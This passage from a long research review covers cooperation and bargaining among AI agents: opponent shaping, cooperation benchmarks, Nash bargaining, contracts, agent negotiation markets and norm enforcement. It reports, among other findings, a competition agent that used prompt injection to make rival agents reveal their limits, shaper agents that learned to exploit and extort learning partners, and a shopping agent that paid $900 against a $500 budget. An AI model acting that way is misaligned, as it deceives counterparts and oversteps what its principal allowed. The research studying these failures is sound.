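| Advantage Alignment with always cooperative | 134 and 102.7 | 44.9 and 37.1 |

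A greedy agent gains a lot from meeting an unconditional cooperator and almost nothing from meeting an Advantage Alignment agent, so a population of unconditional cooperators would give its members a strong reason to turn greedy. *Maintaining cooperation in complex social dilemmas using deep reinforcement learning* (Lerer and Peysakhovich, 2017) describes an alternative, an agent that is nice (it begins by cooperating), provokable (it tries to avoid being exploited) and forgiving (it tries to return to cooperation). Lerer and Peysakhovich built these properties into their agents, while Piche and colleagues' agents learned them. In one game of Trust-and-Split, an agent responded to a greedy claim by claiming everything itself in round 7, then went back to cooperating in round 9 after its partner had done so.

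Piche and colleagues also trained a new agent against a fixed Advantage Alignment agent, as they had against GPT-OSS-120B. This time the new agent found no way to exploit its partner and learned to cooperate, because cooperating earned it the most.

The last row of the table shows that the Advantage Alignment agents took more than their share when their partner never retaliated, although they left that partner far more than a greedy agent would. This result is less reassuring because they might treat a trusting person similarly.

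The method is also unreliable so far. In Trust-and-Split, two of the eight training runs ended up greedy, which implies that the other six averaged about 46 points rather than 41.6. Piche and colleagues tried the same settings on another model, Olmo 3, and all three runs broke down into malformed text. Without the added term (β = 0), every run became greedy. Setting β too high caused a different problem, because an agent could increase the added term by making its own advantages negative. Telling an untrained model to play tit-for-tat worked in the prisoner's dilemma but did not produce robust cooperation in the splitting games.

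### Shaping can also exploit

How an agent uses its influence over a co-player's learning depends on its own reward. Garcia Segura, Hailes and Musolesi (2025) showed this in *Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents* with ShapeLLM, a method that needs no information about the co-player's parameters or advantages.

Two copies of Gemma, a small model with 2 billion parameters, played each other in games of 20 rounds. One copy, the naive learner, updated after every game. The other, the shaper, updated only after five games, and its prompt included a running count of how often each combination of moves had occurred. It could therefore learn how its play in one game affected its co-player's play in the next. Its reward was its own total score over all five games.

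Two naive learners ended up defecting and scored 1 point each per round. When a naive learner played a shaper, the shaper scored 3.96 and the naive learner 0.10. The shaper cooperated often at first, then cut back sharply to a level that kept its co-player cooperating, stayed there for a while, and slowly stopped cooperating almost entirely. The naive learner was still cooperating at the end, though it would have scored ten times as much by defecting too.

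The same method helped in Stag Hunt, a game in which two hunters can each catch a hare alone or catch a more valuable stag together. Nine in ten pairs of naive learners settled for hares, and the average score was 1.30. With a shaper, both players hunted stag and scored 3.96 each. In a version of the prisoner's dilemma where mutual cooperation was the shaper's own best outcome, the shaper also taught its co-player to cooperate. Rewarding the shaper with the sum of both players' points did not work, because the shaper then gained by cooperating even while the other player defected.

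These were small models that chose between two labelled moves and couldn't talk. But the exploitation only required the victim to keep learning from its interactions, and Garcia Segura and colleagues point out that continually updated agents would do this in the real world. An exploiter would not need access to those agents' code or training. LOLA's uneven score against naive learners was an early, mild case of this kind of exploitation.

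### Cooperation from guessing who the partner is

Language models can also adapt within a single conversation without any change to their parameters, which is called in-context learning. Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues at Google used it to get cooperation without a special shaping term (*Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference*, 2026).

The agents played prisoner's dilemmas of 100 rounds. Each agent played half its games against another learning agent and half against simple fixed strategies drawn at random. Each fixed strategy consisted of five probabilities of cooperating, one for the opening move and one for each possible result of the previous round. The agents had to work out which kind of partner they had from its moves alone.

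Under these conditions, agents that maximised only their own reward learned to cooperate with each other. Weis and colleagues traced how this happened by training agents in stages:

1. An agent that trained against the fixed strategies learned to identify its partner during a game and switch to the best response.
2. This made it easy to manipulate. A second agent, trained against a frozen copy of the first, learned to extort it, which means cooperating just enough to keep a partner cooperating while taking the larger share.
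3. Two extorting agents then trained with each other. Each pushed the other to cooperate more, and both ended up cooperating.

The agents fell back into mutual defection if they could see at the start who their partner was, or if they trained only with other learners. Cooperation therefore required the agents to guess their partner's identity.

Without the Advantage Alignment term, Piche and colleagues' agents became greedy even when they trained against earlier versions of themselves. This doesn't necessarily conflict with Weis and colleagues' result, since earlier versions of one agent vary much less than random strategies. But Weis and colleagues used small networks built for this game, and nobody knows yet whether their method would work on a language model that has to read and write messages.

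The way these agents come to cooperate is also a little worrying, because it depends on each being able to put pressure on the other. Stage 2 shows what they learn when a partner adapts to them but doesn't push back, and many people would probably play like that partner.

### What models do without such training

Some language models already cooperate in these games more than people do. *Modeling Human Behavior in the Prisoner's Dilemma with Large Language Models* (Gao and Raffo, 2026) compared five small open models with records of human play. When partners changed from round to round, people cooperated 28.5% of the time, while several of the models cooperated more than 80% of the time. *The Memory Curse* (2026) reports that Gemma 3 12B and two Llama models cooperated in nearly every round, no matter how much of the game's history they could see. GPT-OSS-20B cooperated 99% of the time when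 it could see one past round, but 25% of the time when it could see 80 rounds.

A model that cooperates regardless of what has happened is an unconditional cooperator, which other players can exploit by defecting. High cooperation rates in a benchmark can therefore be a bad sign.

More recent models behaved very differently in a larger comparison. *CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested six models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash, in four social dilemmas. In one-off games, the newer models nearly always defected, while the older GPT-4o cooperated about half the time in most of the games. Tewolde and colleagues told every model to maximise its own points, which may partly explain the contrast with the earlier results.

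They then changed the games in ways that make cooperation rational. On their scale, 0 is the payoff when everyone defects and 1 is the payoff when everyone cooperates.

| Arrangement | Average payoff |
|---|---|
| One-off game | 0.07 |
| Same partner in repeated rounds | 0.59 |
| New partner each round, with a record of the partner's past moves | 0.32 |
| The same, with records of the partner's past partners as well | 0.23 |
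| A mediator that players can let choose for them | 0.70 |
| Contracts that make payments depend on actions | 0.80 |

Reputation worked badly, although in theory it can support full cooperation. Models cooperated less with a partner that had cooperated in the last round than with one that had no record. They appear to be much better at returning help they received than at rewarding a partner for helping someone else, which is a serious weakness in agents that will mostly deal with strangers.

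Tewolde and colleagues also simulated a population in which users keep switching to whichever model scores best. In one-off games, this drove out the more cooperative models. When the games were repeated, or included mediators or contracts, the average payoff rose to 0.99 or more. Competition between models therefore doesn't have to make them worse if the rules of the game let conditional cooperators earn more than defectors.

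### The red and blue buttons

Developers increasingly train models to reason through mathematics and coding problems, and some suspect this makes the models less cooperative. Agarwal, writing for Softmax, illustrates the idea with a poll that spread online. In the poll, everyone presses a red or blue button. If more than half press blue, everyone lives; otherwise, only those who pressed red live.

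Models often chose blue when they answered quickly but more often chose red when they reasoned at length, usually because a person who presses red survives whatever the others do. Agarwal sees the quick answer as a social habit learned from human text, and the slower one as valid but badly incomplete because it treats everyone else's choice as fixed. Agarwal accepts that the results are not conclusive, because small changes in wording can change a model's answer.

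The poll is a poor test of selfishness, though. It isn't a social dilemma, because everyone lives if everyone presses red. It is more like the two robots in the corridor, with two good outcomes and a bad one if people fail to coordinate. The most people die when just under half press blue. Red saves everyone only if nobody presses blue, while blue saves everyone even if nearly half press red. The best choice depends on what others are likely to do, which a model can't work out from the rules alone.

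*CoopEval* also complicates the suspicion about reasoning, because newer models defected in one-off games whether or not they reasoned first.

Agarwal proposes "Reinforcement Learning from Social Evolution", in which agents earn rewards for reasoning well about each other and for staying in cooperative arrangements that last when incentives change. No experiment has tested this yet. Piche and colleagues' naive agents interacted repeatedly, exchanged messages and faced consequences for breaking trust, but still became greedy. Putting agents in a social environment is evidently not enough to make them cooperate, and the proposal doesn't yet specify a reward or learning rule that would do better.

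### One persuasive agent in a group

Training every agent is impossible when different companies own them. Hsing, Zheng and colleagues (2026) asked in *You Only Align Once* whether a few trained agents, which they call seeds, could get the others to cooperate.

The study used the Red-Black Game, a prisoner's dilemma between two teams of five. In each of ten rounds, the members of a team speak in turn and then vote on whether to cooperate. If both teams cooperate, each gains 3 points, and if both defect, each loses 3. If only one team defects, it gains 6 and the other loses 6. These points are multiplied by three in round 5, five in round 8 and ten in round 10.

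Hsing and colleagues made a seed by having a large model, Kimi-K2, play 10,000 games and argue for cooperation. They kept the examples that combined a cooperative choice with a principled argument, and trained the smaller Qwen3-14B to imitate them. A team of five ordinary Qwen3-14B models cooperated in 24.8% of rounds. Replacing one of them with a seed raised this to 62.2%, and a team of only seeds reached 95.6%.

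The arguments produced most of the increase in cooperation. When the seed could only announce its vote, cooperation fell to 38%. Training on general reasoning examples instead of cooperative ones had little effect. Some of the increase remained after Hsing and colleagues replaced three seeds with ordinary models. Cooperation fell from 100% to 82.5%, still far above the original level, although the new members could see the results of the previous round.

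Results were weaker where agents met only in pairs. In Sugarscape, a simulated world where 100 agents must trade sugar and spice to survive, a population of trained agents completed 91.5% of its trades, compared with 21.6% for untrained agents. Both populations had instructions to exploit others. Every agent in the successful population was trained, so the comparison can't show whether trained agents influence untrained ones. When Hsing and colleagues mixed trained agents into a neutral population, the results were weaker than the paper's title suggests. Trades between two untrained agents succeeded 34.8% of the time with no trained agents present, 30.2% when trained agents made up 40% of the population and 38.2% when they made up half.

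The seeds' training examples also left out reasoning based on retaliation, so the seeds are closer to unconditional cooperators than Piche and colleagues' agents are. A team that follows advice to cooperate in the last round loses 60 points if the other team defects. A seed can also persuade other models to defect. When Hsing and colleagues trained a seed to argue for defection and put it among Llama models, cooperation fell from 62% to 13%.

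### Would any of this carry over to people?

None of these training experiments had a trained agent play against a person. *Playing Against the Machine* (2026) describes a laboratory experiment in which 234 participants played repeated prisoner's dilemmas with either GPT-5.2 or another person, and could talk to the AI in ordinary language. It presents this as the first controlled experiment of its kind. But GPT-5.2 is a general-purpose model, so the experiment doesn't test Advantage Alignment or any of the other methods.

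These games would be harder with people, who may let a partner down because of a misunderstanding or a bad day. The current tests don't cover this. In Trust-and-Split, each player sees exactly what the other claimed and what it was worth. The Advantage Alignment term depends on how well the agent has been doing, which is not quite the same as how well its partner meant to treat it, so an agent trained this way could punish honest mistakes. Most of the games also have only two players. *Towards Sustainable Investment Policies Informed by Opponent Shaping* (Duque, Ciuca and colleagues, 2026) gives a version of the formula for larger groups, which adds up one term for each other agent, but Piche and colleagues did not test it on language models.

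The payoffs are also artificial. Perrault and Wilder (2026), in *Identity, Incentives, and Cooperative Behavior for AI*, point out that it is unclear what a model wants, or whether points in a game mean anything to it. They placed current models in a simulated economy where each had to earn credits to cover its running costs, and found that changing how the task or the model's role was described could change its behaviour dramatically.

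Perrault and Wilder also suggest a way to tell whether an agent cares about its partner or cooperates only for what it gets in return. Researchers can vary only whether the partner will find out what the agent chose. If the agent helps less when its choice stays secret, at least part of its cooperation was strategic. Researchers could adapt Piche and colleagues' games for this by hiding the claims in some rounds and telling the agents which rounds those are. An agent that had learned only tit-for-tat would have good reason to claim all the coins in those rounds.

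## Bargaining between agents with different ideas of fairness

The prisoner's dilemma has only one cooperative outcome to aim for. Many real dealings have several, and each party prefers a different one. Two agents can then both want a fair deal and be willing to keep to it, but still end up with nothing because they disagree about what is fair.

### Three ways to choose a deal

A bargaining problem consists of the deals that two parties could make and the disagreement point, which is what each party gets if they make no deal. A deal is worth u₁ to the first party and u₂ to the second, and the disagreement point is worth d₁ and d₂. Suppose Ana and Ben get 0 each if they disagree, and can choose either an even deal, worth 4 to each, or an uneven one, worth 9 to Ana and 2 to Ben. Both of them would do better with either deal than with no deal, but Ana prefers the uneven deal and Ben prefers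 the even one.

A welfare function gives each deal a score for the pair as a whole. Three common ones don't all agree here:

| Welfare function | What it maximises | Even deal (4, 4) | Uneven deal (9, 2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Egalitarian | The smaller of the two gains | **4** | 2 |
| Utilitarian | u₁ + u₂ | 8 | **11** |
| Nash | (u₁ − d₁)(u₂ − d₂) | 16 | **18** |

If Ana's agent insists on the highest total and Ben's agent insists on equal shares, they make no deal and both get 0. Both principles are reasonable, but each also favors the person whose agent insists on it.

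The deal with the highest product is the Nash bargaining solution, which John Nash proposed in 1950. Singh, Borkotokey and Kumar (2026), in *Differentiable Normative Guidance for Nash Bargaining Solution Recovery*, list the four requirements behind it. The deal must be efficient, so that no other deal would make one party better off without making the other worse off. Parties in identical positions must get the same. Changing the units that measure one party's payoff must make no difference. Finally, removing an option that the parties would not have chosen anyway must not change their choice. Nash proved that only the product rule meets all four. (The proof assumes that the parties can also agree on a lottery. For Ana and Ben, the best lottery gives the uneven deal a 60% chance. It is worth 7 to Ana and 2.8 to Ben on average, for a product of 19.6.)

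The requirement about units matters because there is no common scale for comparing how much two people value something. Multiplying Ben's payoffs by three changes the deals to (4, 12) and (9, 6). The egalitarian rule then switches to the deal worth 9 to Ana, and the utilitarian rule switches to the other. The Nash products become 48 and 54, so the Nash rule still picks the deal worth 9 to Ana.

But the Nash solution does depend on what each party can fall back on. If Ben has another offer worth 1, the products are 4 × 3 = 12 for the even deal and 9 × 1 = 9 for the uneven one, so the even deal wins. If instead Ana has another offer worth 3, the products are 1 × 4 = 4 and 6 × 2 = 12, so the uneven deal wins. A party therefore tends to get more if it has good alternatives and less if it badly needs a deal. Rational parties who take turns making offers also end up close to the Nash solution if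 they are patient enough. So the rule can be used to predict how hard bargaining will end as well as to judge what is fair, and it will not protect a weak party from a strong one.

### Well-meaning agents that fail together

Companies will often train their agents separately and may give them different welfare functions. *Normative Disagreement as a Challenge for Cooperative AI* (Stastny, Lyzhov and colleagues, 2021) calls the resulting conflict normative disagreement. In the paper's simplest game, two players repeatedly choose between a Bach concert and a Stravinsky concert, and get nothing unless they choose the same one.

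| | Other chooses Bach | Other chooses Stravinsky |
|---|---|---|
| **Choose Bach** | 4, 1 | 0, 0 |
| **Choose Stravinsky** | 0, 0 | 2, 2 |

The utilitarian rule favours Bach and the egalitarian rule favours Stravinsky. The Nash product is 4 for both, but a fair coin toss between them has a higher product, 3 × 1.5 = 4.5. The rules disagree because the game is asymmetric. If the payoffs were (3, 2) and (2, 3), a coin toss would satisfy every impartial welfare function, so reasonable agents would have little to argue about.

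Stastny and colleagues trained agents in this game with two methods: LOLA, the opponent-shaping method that produced tit-for-tat in the prisoner's dilemma, and a form of tit-for-tat that learns to cooperate according to a chosen welfare function and to punish a partner who departs from it. In the prisoner's dilemma and the ordinary Coin Game, agents from separate training runs usually cooperated. In asymmetric games, they did slightly worse than agents trained together when they had the same welfare function, and much worse when they had different ones. LOLA agents had the same problem without being given a welfare function, because some training runs settled on Bach and others on Stravinsky.

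An agent may also mistake a different standard of fairness for cheating. In a version of the Coin Game, the players earn the highest total by always collecting shared coins together, but one player gains more from this than the other. A rule that takes inequality into account would let the player who gains less sometimes take a coin alone. A partner that wants the highest total could see this as defection. Some of the agents did punish partners that were only following another impartial standard.

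To fix this, Stastny and colleagues gave each agent a list of acceptable welfare functions. When a partner does something unexpected, the agent first checks whether the partner is following a different welfare function. If so, the agent picks again from its own list. It punishes only behaviour it classes as defection. Pairs of these agents failed to coordinate only when their lists had nothing in common.

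However, a flexible agent, which accepts either standard, will end up following the one its partner insists on. In the concert game, a player who will only go to Bach gets 4 when paired with a flexible partner, who gets 1. Each owner therefore has a reason to make its agent stubborn, but two stubborn agents with different standards get nothing. Stastny and colleagues regard this trade-off as fundamental, which would mean that better training might reduce it but not remove it.

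They suggest that future agents could discuss which principle to use, which would require agents to have reasons for their standards. Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues (2025), in *Full-Stack Alignment*, point out that a ranking of outcomes contains no such reasons. If one group ranks free speech above moderation and another does the reverse, the rankings make a disagreement of principle look like a difference in taste. An agent that knows why its owner wants equal shares might recognise a case where the reason doesn't apply, and could then accept unequal shares for a reason other than pressure from the other agent.

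### Making disagreement less costly

Agents that can't agree on a fair deal may still be able to agree on a less harmful way to handle their disagreement. *Safe Pareto Improvements for Delegated Game Playing* (Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2021) gives the example of two countries that both want a desert containing oil. Each appoints a commission to decide whether to demand the desert. Both countries keep an army ready because they could be invaded without one, and if both demand the desert, they go to war.

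| | Other demands | Other refrains |
|---|---|---|
| **Demand** | −3, −3 | 2, 0 |
| **Refrain** | 0, 2 | 1, 1 |

Each parliament could tell its commission to do without an army, on condition that the other parliament does the same. Each would also tell its commission to decide as if conflicting demands would still give each side −3. The commissions would then face the same table as before, so they should make the same choices. But if both demand the desert, neither side has an army to fight with, and each country actually gets 1 instead of −3. All other outcomes have the same payoffs as before.

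Without the false cost, each commission would do best to demand the desert every time, and both countries would always get 1. A country that expected to win the desert unopposed, for a payoff of 2, would then have no reason to agree to the plan. With the false cost, neither country can lose by agreeing, whatever it expected to happen. If each commission demands the desert a quarter of the time, for example, the plan prevents war in 1 case in 16, which raises each country's average payoff from 0.75 to 1.

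This is a safe Pareto improvement, a change that leaves every party at least as well off as before, however the original game would have gone. It relies on the assumption that the commissions ignore options that are always worse and play games with the same structure in the same way. The parliaments must also be able to give binding instructions that the other side can see. This may be easier for AI agents, which can sometimes read each other's code.

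A safe Pareto improvement avoids a dispute that often blocks ordinary deals, because the parties don't have to agree on, or even reveal, what they expect to happen without a deal. In the game of Chicken, two drivers head toward each other and each hopes the other will swerve. A coin toss to decide who swerves seems fair, but Sauerberg and Oesterheld (2026), in *Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements*, note that neither driver will want it if each expects the other to swerve anyway. Even a driver who doesn't expect the other to swerve has a reason to claim otherwise.

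Such improvements do not exist in every game. Sauerberg and Oesterheld found that, in randomly generated games, they become much more common and more valuable if the players can also promise to pay each other depending on the result. *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* (2024) takes another approach. Its agents first work out what their usual strategies would produce, then "renegotiate" to something better for both if the result is wasteful.

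None of this determines who should get the desert. A country that would have given way still gives way, so the method preserves any imbalance of power. It also depends on commitments, which can backfire. If Ana's agent binds itself to the uneven deal and Ben's binds itself to the even one before either can check on the other, both will get nothing.

### Contracts between learning agents

A contract can remove the temptation to cheat by changing what the agents earn. In *Get It in Writing*, Christoffersen, Haupt and Hadfield-Menell (2022) added contracts to multi-agent reinforcement learning. One agent proposes a rule for transferring reward, and the contract takes effect only if every other agent accepts. The agents then act as they like, but the transfers happen automatically, so no agent can break the contract.

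The simplest example uses the prisoner's dilemma payoffs from the LOLA experiments, where a lone defector gets 0 and its partner gets −3. Under the proposed contract, any player who defects gives the other player 1.5.

| | Other cooperates | Other defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Cooperate** | −1, −1 | −1.5, −1.5 |
| **Defect** | −1.5, −1.5 | −2, −2 |

Each player now does better by cooperating, whatever the other does. Both also have a reason to sign the contract, since each can expect −1 with it and −2 without it. Simply letting agents reward each other is not enough, because an agent that can decide later whether to give a reward has no selfish reason to do so.

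Christoffersen and colleagues proved that if the agents can see the full state of the game and the range of possible contracts is wide enough, every equilibrium that doesn't rely on empty threats gives the group its highest possible total reward. In simulations of traffic, pollution and shared resources, their training method did nearly as well as a single controller in charge of all the agents, and sometimes better.

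The proof also shows that these contracts can be unfair, because the proposer offers the others only just enough to make them accept and keeps the entire gain. If Ana could propose a contract with side payments, she would choose the uneven deal, worth 11 in total, and have Ben pay her his 2. If Ben made the proposal, he would take all 11. Both contracts are efficient, and who benefits depends only on who proposes. A person might well refuse such an offer, but the theory assumes that an agent accepts if it loses nothing by doing so.

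### Contracts that language models write themselves

In Wyse, Bustos and colleagues' *Commitment To Cooperation With Self-Negotiated Contracts* (2026), both parties negotiate the terms. Two copies of a language model play on a board of red and blue squares. To enter a square, a player must give up a chip of that colour. One player starts with red chips and the other with blue, and each also gets two green chips for the start and finish. Reaching the finish earns 20 points, plus 5 for every chip left over. On some boards neither player can finish without the other's chips, and on others only the blue player needs help.

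Without a contract, players can promise to pay for each other's later moves, but they don't have to keep their promises. Across the six models tested, players failed to make 32% of the promised payments when they came due, in some cases because they had run out of chips. The failure rate ranged from 1% for Claude Haiku 4.5 to 94% for Qwen-3-30B.

To make a contract, the players talk for up to eight turns. In the most successful version, a separate model then turns their agreement into short structured data that lists who will pay for which squares. Both players must accept this text. The game then makes the payments automatically, and a player who cannot pay scores zero. With these contracts, the average joint score rose from 77% to 89% of the maximum.

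Contracts in ordinary language did worse than structured ones. The judge model reread the whole negotiation at every move to decide whether the agreement covered it. On boards where each player needed the other, both finished in 46% of games, compared with 61% without a contract and 79% with structured ones. The terms were about as generous in both versions. But most contracts didn't cover every square the players needed, and players with ordinary-language contracts made fewer extra trades to fill the gaps. When they refused a trade, they usually gave the contract as the reason, even though it was not enough.

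On boards where the red player could finish alone, structured contracts raised the blue player's score by 68% and made no significant difference to the red player's. Wyse and colleagues suggest that the models failed to find terms that would have used the red player's stronger position, and fell back on balanced ones. More capable models might find those terms, so the weaker player's gain may not last.

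The advantage was easier to see with a different kind of contract, in which the players bargained over shares of the 20 points for finishing. On 39% of the unequal boards, the contract gave points to only one player. Red players who made take-it-or-leave-it offers gained an average of 7.4 points from the agreement. The same models thus agreed on fairly even or very uneven terms depending on what they were bargaining over. In all of these games a model played against a copy of itself, mostly once per board, so the results cannot show how it would treat a person or a weaker model.

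### People and models at the bargaining table

People bring their own ideas of fairness to a negotiation. In *Strategic Tradeoffs Between Humans and AI in Multi-Agent Bargaining*, Qian, Zhu and colleagues (2026) had 216 people trade coloured chips in groups of three. Everyone valued a green chip at $0.50, but each player had private values for the other colours. Players received their gains from trading as real money. The researchers then gave the same starting positions to groups of language models and to groups of Bayesian agents, programs that estimate the other players' values from the trades those players accept and refuse.

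In the version with three colours, people achieved 59% of the highest possible gain and GPT-4o achieved 62%. The Bayesian agents did best, with 74% to 80% across all versions, by making self-interested offers that other players often refused. Gemini 1.5 Pro achieved 42% to 45%.

People and GPT-4o reached similar totals in different ways. People tended to offer as many chips as they asked for, even though they were dealing with strangers and had no reputation to protect. The language models often offered more chips than they asked for, sometimes five for one, and other models usually accepted. The models making these offers gave away chips they could have used for better trades later.

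People's habit of swapping equal numbers of chips is another standard of fairness, and it doesn't guarantee equal gains. Suppose two players both value green chips at $0.50, but the first values blue chips at $0.45 and the second values them at $0.90. If the first player trades a blue chip for a green one, that player gains $0.05 and the other gains $0.40. Equal swaps are easy to agree on because nobody has to reveal private values, which may be part of their appeal.

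Qian and colleagues never put people and models in the same group. They worry that people may start to exploit a model once they learn it is easy-going, and that repeated dealings with ruthless agents could make people less inclined to offer even trades. Both language models date from 2024, so their generosity may not be typical of current models.

*Advancing AI Negotiations* (Vaccaro, Caoson and colleagues, 2025) describes a competition at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) that tested what makes a good AI negotiator. In it, 253 people wrote instructions for agents that all ran on the same model, GPT-4o-mini. The agents negotiated over the price of a chair, the terms of a tenancy and a job offer. The first version of the study covers about 120,000 negotiations, and the published version covers more than 180,000, according to MIT Sloan.

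Agents with warmer instructions reached more deals and left their counterparts more satisfied, but they got less from the deals they reached. Agents with more dominant instructions got more from each deal, though the two sides gained less in total.

The overall winner had instructions to prepare thoroughly before speaking. It worked out its goals, its price limits, what the other side probably wanted and which strategy to use, and kept this analysis hidden. It reached a deal in 81% of its negotiations. It ranked in the 99th percentile for the total value of its deals, the 93rd for the value it took for itself and the 97th for how satisfied its counterparts were.

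The agent that took the most for itself used prompt injection, putting commands in its messages that made other agents reveal what they were prepared to offer. Its counterparts were among the least satisfied in the competition, and because the organisers included satisfaction in the score, it did not win the overall prize. It would have won in a market where only the price counted.

### When one person's agent is better than another's

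Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) describes a market in which Claude models traded real goods for 69 of the company's employees. In December 2025, the models interviewed the employees about what they wanted to buy and sell, then traded for them without checking back. Each employee had $100 to spend. The goods ranged from a bag of ping-pong balls to a snowboard. One agent bought the snowboard for a man who already owned the same model. In the market whose deals were honored, the agents made 186 deals worth just over $4,000 in total.

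Anthropic also ran three other versions of the market without carrying out the trades. In two of the four versions, each person had a 50% chance of getting Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model, instead of Claude Opus 4.5, then the company's strongest. The participants did not know this.

| Effect of having Opus instead of Haiku | Estimate |
|---|---|
| Deals completed per person | About 2 more |
| Price of the same item when selling | $2.68 higher |
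| Price of the same item when buying | $2.45 lower |
| Rating of a deal's fairness (4 is the midpoint) | 4.05 against 4.06 |

These differences are 12% or 13% of the average price, which was about $20. In one case, the same buyer paid $65 for a broken bicycle when Opus represented the seller and $38 for the same bicycle when Haiku did. The price estimates may be somewhat too high, since Opus agents may also have been better at finding good opportunities.

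The people with weaker agents did not seem to notice. After seeing the results of all four markets, 17 of the 28 people who had Opus in one mixed market and Haiku in the other preferred what Opus had got them and 11 preferred what Haiku had, a split that could easily be chance. The sample was small, and everyone in it worked for the company that makes the agents, but the result is still troubling because people usually find out that they have a bad negotiator by feeling cheated.

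Telling an agent to bargain aggressively made no significant difference to prices or to the chance of a sale. The choice of model mattered more, so a person with a weak agent could not compensate by telling it to be tougher. Stanford HAI's *The Art of the Automated Negotiation* reports a smaller gap in simulated shopping, where buyers with weaker agents tended to pay about 2% more. It also describes a more serious failure, in which an agent with a $500 budget for a phone agreed to pay $900.

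A better agent creates value when it finds a deal that would not have happened otherwise. When it only raises the price of something that would have sold anyway, the seller's gain is the buyer's loss. If everyone paid for a better agent, those gains would largely cancel out, but anyone who stopped paying would lose money. People could end up in a social dilemma over the quality of their agents, and those who couldn't afford good ones would be worse off.

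### Does training on deals teach fairness?

An agent that learns from its own side's payoff has no reason to value fairness in itself. It will learn to make offers that others accept, and these may be fair if its partners refuse unfair ones. Its owner might not want anything more. Wyse and colleagues argue that an agent acting for someone must put that person's interests first, since nobody wants an agent with access to their bank account to be generous to every stranger who asks.

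Imitating people isn't a reliable solution. Human negotiators are often swayed by the first offer and settle before looking for a better deal. Singh and colleagues warn that models trained on human negotiations copy these faults, along with any bias against weaker parties. They steer their own model toward the Nash solution as it generates a deal. In their tests, it never left a party worse off than at the disagreement point, and on two sets of human negotiations it achieved 54% and 89% of the best possible Nash product. But Singh and colleagues chose the standard of fairness themselves, so the model did not have to learn one.

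The Nash bargaining solution would also leave a person with little if an AI system no longer needed them. Suppose the two are dividing 10 coins, and without a deal the AI would get 6 and the person nothing. A deal adds 4 coins to that total, which the Nash solution splits equally, so the AI ends up with 8 and the person with 2.

Satisfaction is a poor measure of fairness, so an agent rewarded for satisfying its counterparts could learn to make bad deals feel good to them. The winner of the MIT competition took a large share for itself and still pleased the other side. In Project Deal, people rated their deals as equally fair regardless of which model bargained for them.

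A more direct test would have the same agent represent each side in turn, with the same facts. An agent with a consistent idea of fairness would aim for the same deal both times, while one that only seeks an advantage would change its idea of a fair price to suit its client. Researchers could also vary the skill of the other bargainer and see whether weaker ones get worse terms. Project Deal offers a rough version of this second test. Opus sold at an average price of $18.63 to another Opus agent and $24.18 to Haiku.

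## Simulated societies that learn rules and punish violations

A weak bargainer is better off when a rule limits what the stronger side can take and other members of the group enforce that rule. The "immune system" that Emmett Shear proposed for groups of AI agents depends on third-party punishment, which is punishment by someone who was not harmed. Such punishment works only if agents learn the rule and have a reason to enforce it. Researchers have studied both conditions in simulated societies, first with small learning programs and more recently with language models.

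### A world with a poisonous berry

In *Spurious normativity enhances learning of compliance and enforcement behavior in artificial agents*, Köster, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2022) trained populations of 12 agents, eight at a time, in a small two-dimensional world full of berries. The berries come in 24 colours and are worth 4 points each, and there are enough for everyone. Pink berries are poisonous, but the poison takes effect only 100 time steps after an agent eats one. From then on, every berry the agent eats is worth 1 point. The agent has eaten many other berries by the time the poison takes effect, so it can hardly tell which one harmed it.

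People have faced the same problem. *Silly rules improve the capacity of agents to learn stable enforcement* (Köster, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2020), an earlier version of the study, describes Latin American groups who add a handful of ash to the pot when they cook maize. The ash helps the body absorb niacin and so prevents pellagra, a potentially fatal disease. The cooks generally know only that adding ash is their tradition.

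Agents can also fire a punishing beam at each other. Köster and colleagues compared three conditions:

- With no rule, firing the beam always loses points.
- With a useful rule, pink berries are taboo. An agent that eats one changes colour, which the others can see but it cannot. Hitting a marked agent earns points and removes the mark.
- With a useful rule and a pointless one, a harmless colour is taboo as well. Eating it produces exactly the same mark.

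| Who the beam hits | Punisher | Target | Group total |
|---|---|---|---|
| An unmarked agent | −20 | −35 | −55 |
| A marked agent | +15 | −35 | −20 |

A punishment of 35 points lowers an agent's score as much as the poison does over about 12 berries, but the punishment can come soon after the offence, when the agent can still connect the two.

Without a rule, the agents never learned to avoid pink berries. With the useful rule, they soon spent less time poisoned, and the group earned more points than groups without a rule, even after subtracting the points lost through punishment. Adding the pointless rule raised the total further for part of the training. Köster and colleagues divided training into ten periods and compared 15 populations under each set of rules. Populations that also had the pointless rule were significantly ahead in the fourth, fifth and sixth periods, and the differences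 in the fourth and fifth remained significant after correcting for the ten comparisons. They had no significant advantage later, so the pointless rule sped up learning without clearly improving the final result.

### Why the pointless rule helped

The agents first stopped shooting unmarked agents, then became better at hitting marked ones. They started to avoid taboo berries only after that, because until then eating them had carried little risk of punishment.

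The pointless rule helped by giving the agents more practice at punishing. If a fraction p of an agent's hits land on marked agents, its average gain per hit is

15p − 20(1−p) = 35p − 20,

which is positive only if p is above 4/7, or about 57%. An agent that can't yet tell who is marked will therefore lose points by punishing. Early in training, when agents eat more or less at random, two taboos produce about twice as many marked agents as one does, so there are more chances to learn what a mark means.

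Agents use the same skill to chase and hit an offender whichever rule the offender broke, but to comply, they have to learn to recognise each forbidden colour separately. The extra rule therefore improved enforcement of both rules, although it forbade a harmless food. Late in training, agents with two taboos ate fewer forbidden berries in total than agents with one.

To check this explanation, Köster and colleagues took agents out of training and put each in an empty room with a single berry or marked agent. Agents that had trained with the pointless rule were quicker to punish the marked agent and more reluctant to eat the pink berry. Among populations with only the useful rule, those that punished more early in training had much less poisoning later (a correlation of −0.79). Among populations with both rules, the correlation was −0.39, which could be chance in a sample of 15.

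The designers supplied both the rules and the reward for enforcing them. Köster and colleagues compare this to medieval Iceland, where an official declared the law but private citizens had to enforce it, and could take an outlaw's property without penalty. The experiment doesn't explain where such rewards come from. It also has no victim, because an agent that eats a pink berry poisons only itself. It shows that agents can learn to enforce a rule when they are rewarded for it, but not that they would protect a weaker party who has nothing to offer them.

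### Silly rules as a source of information

*Legible Normativity for AI Alignment* (Hadfield-Menell, Andrus and Hadfield, 2018) had already suggested another benefit of pointless rules. The paper calls a rule "silly" if following it brings no direct material benefit to anyone else, though the people who follow it may take it very seriously.

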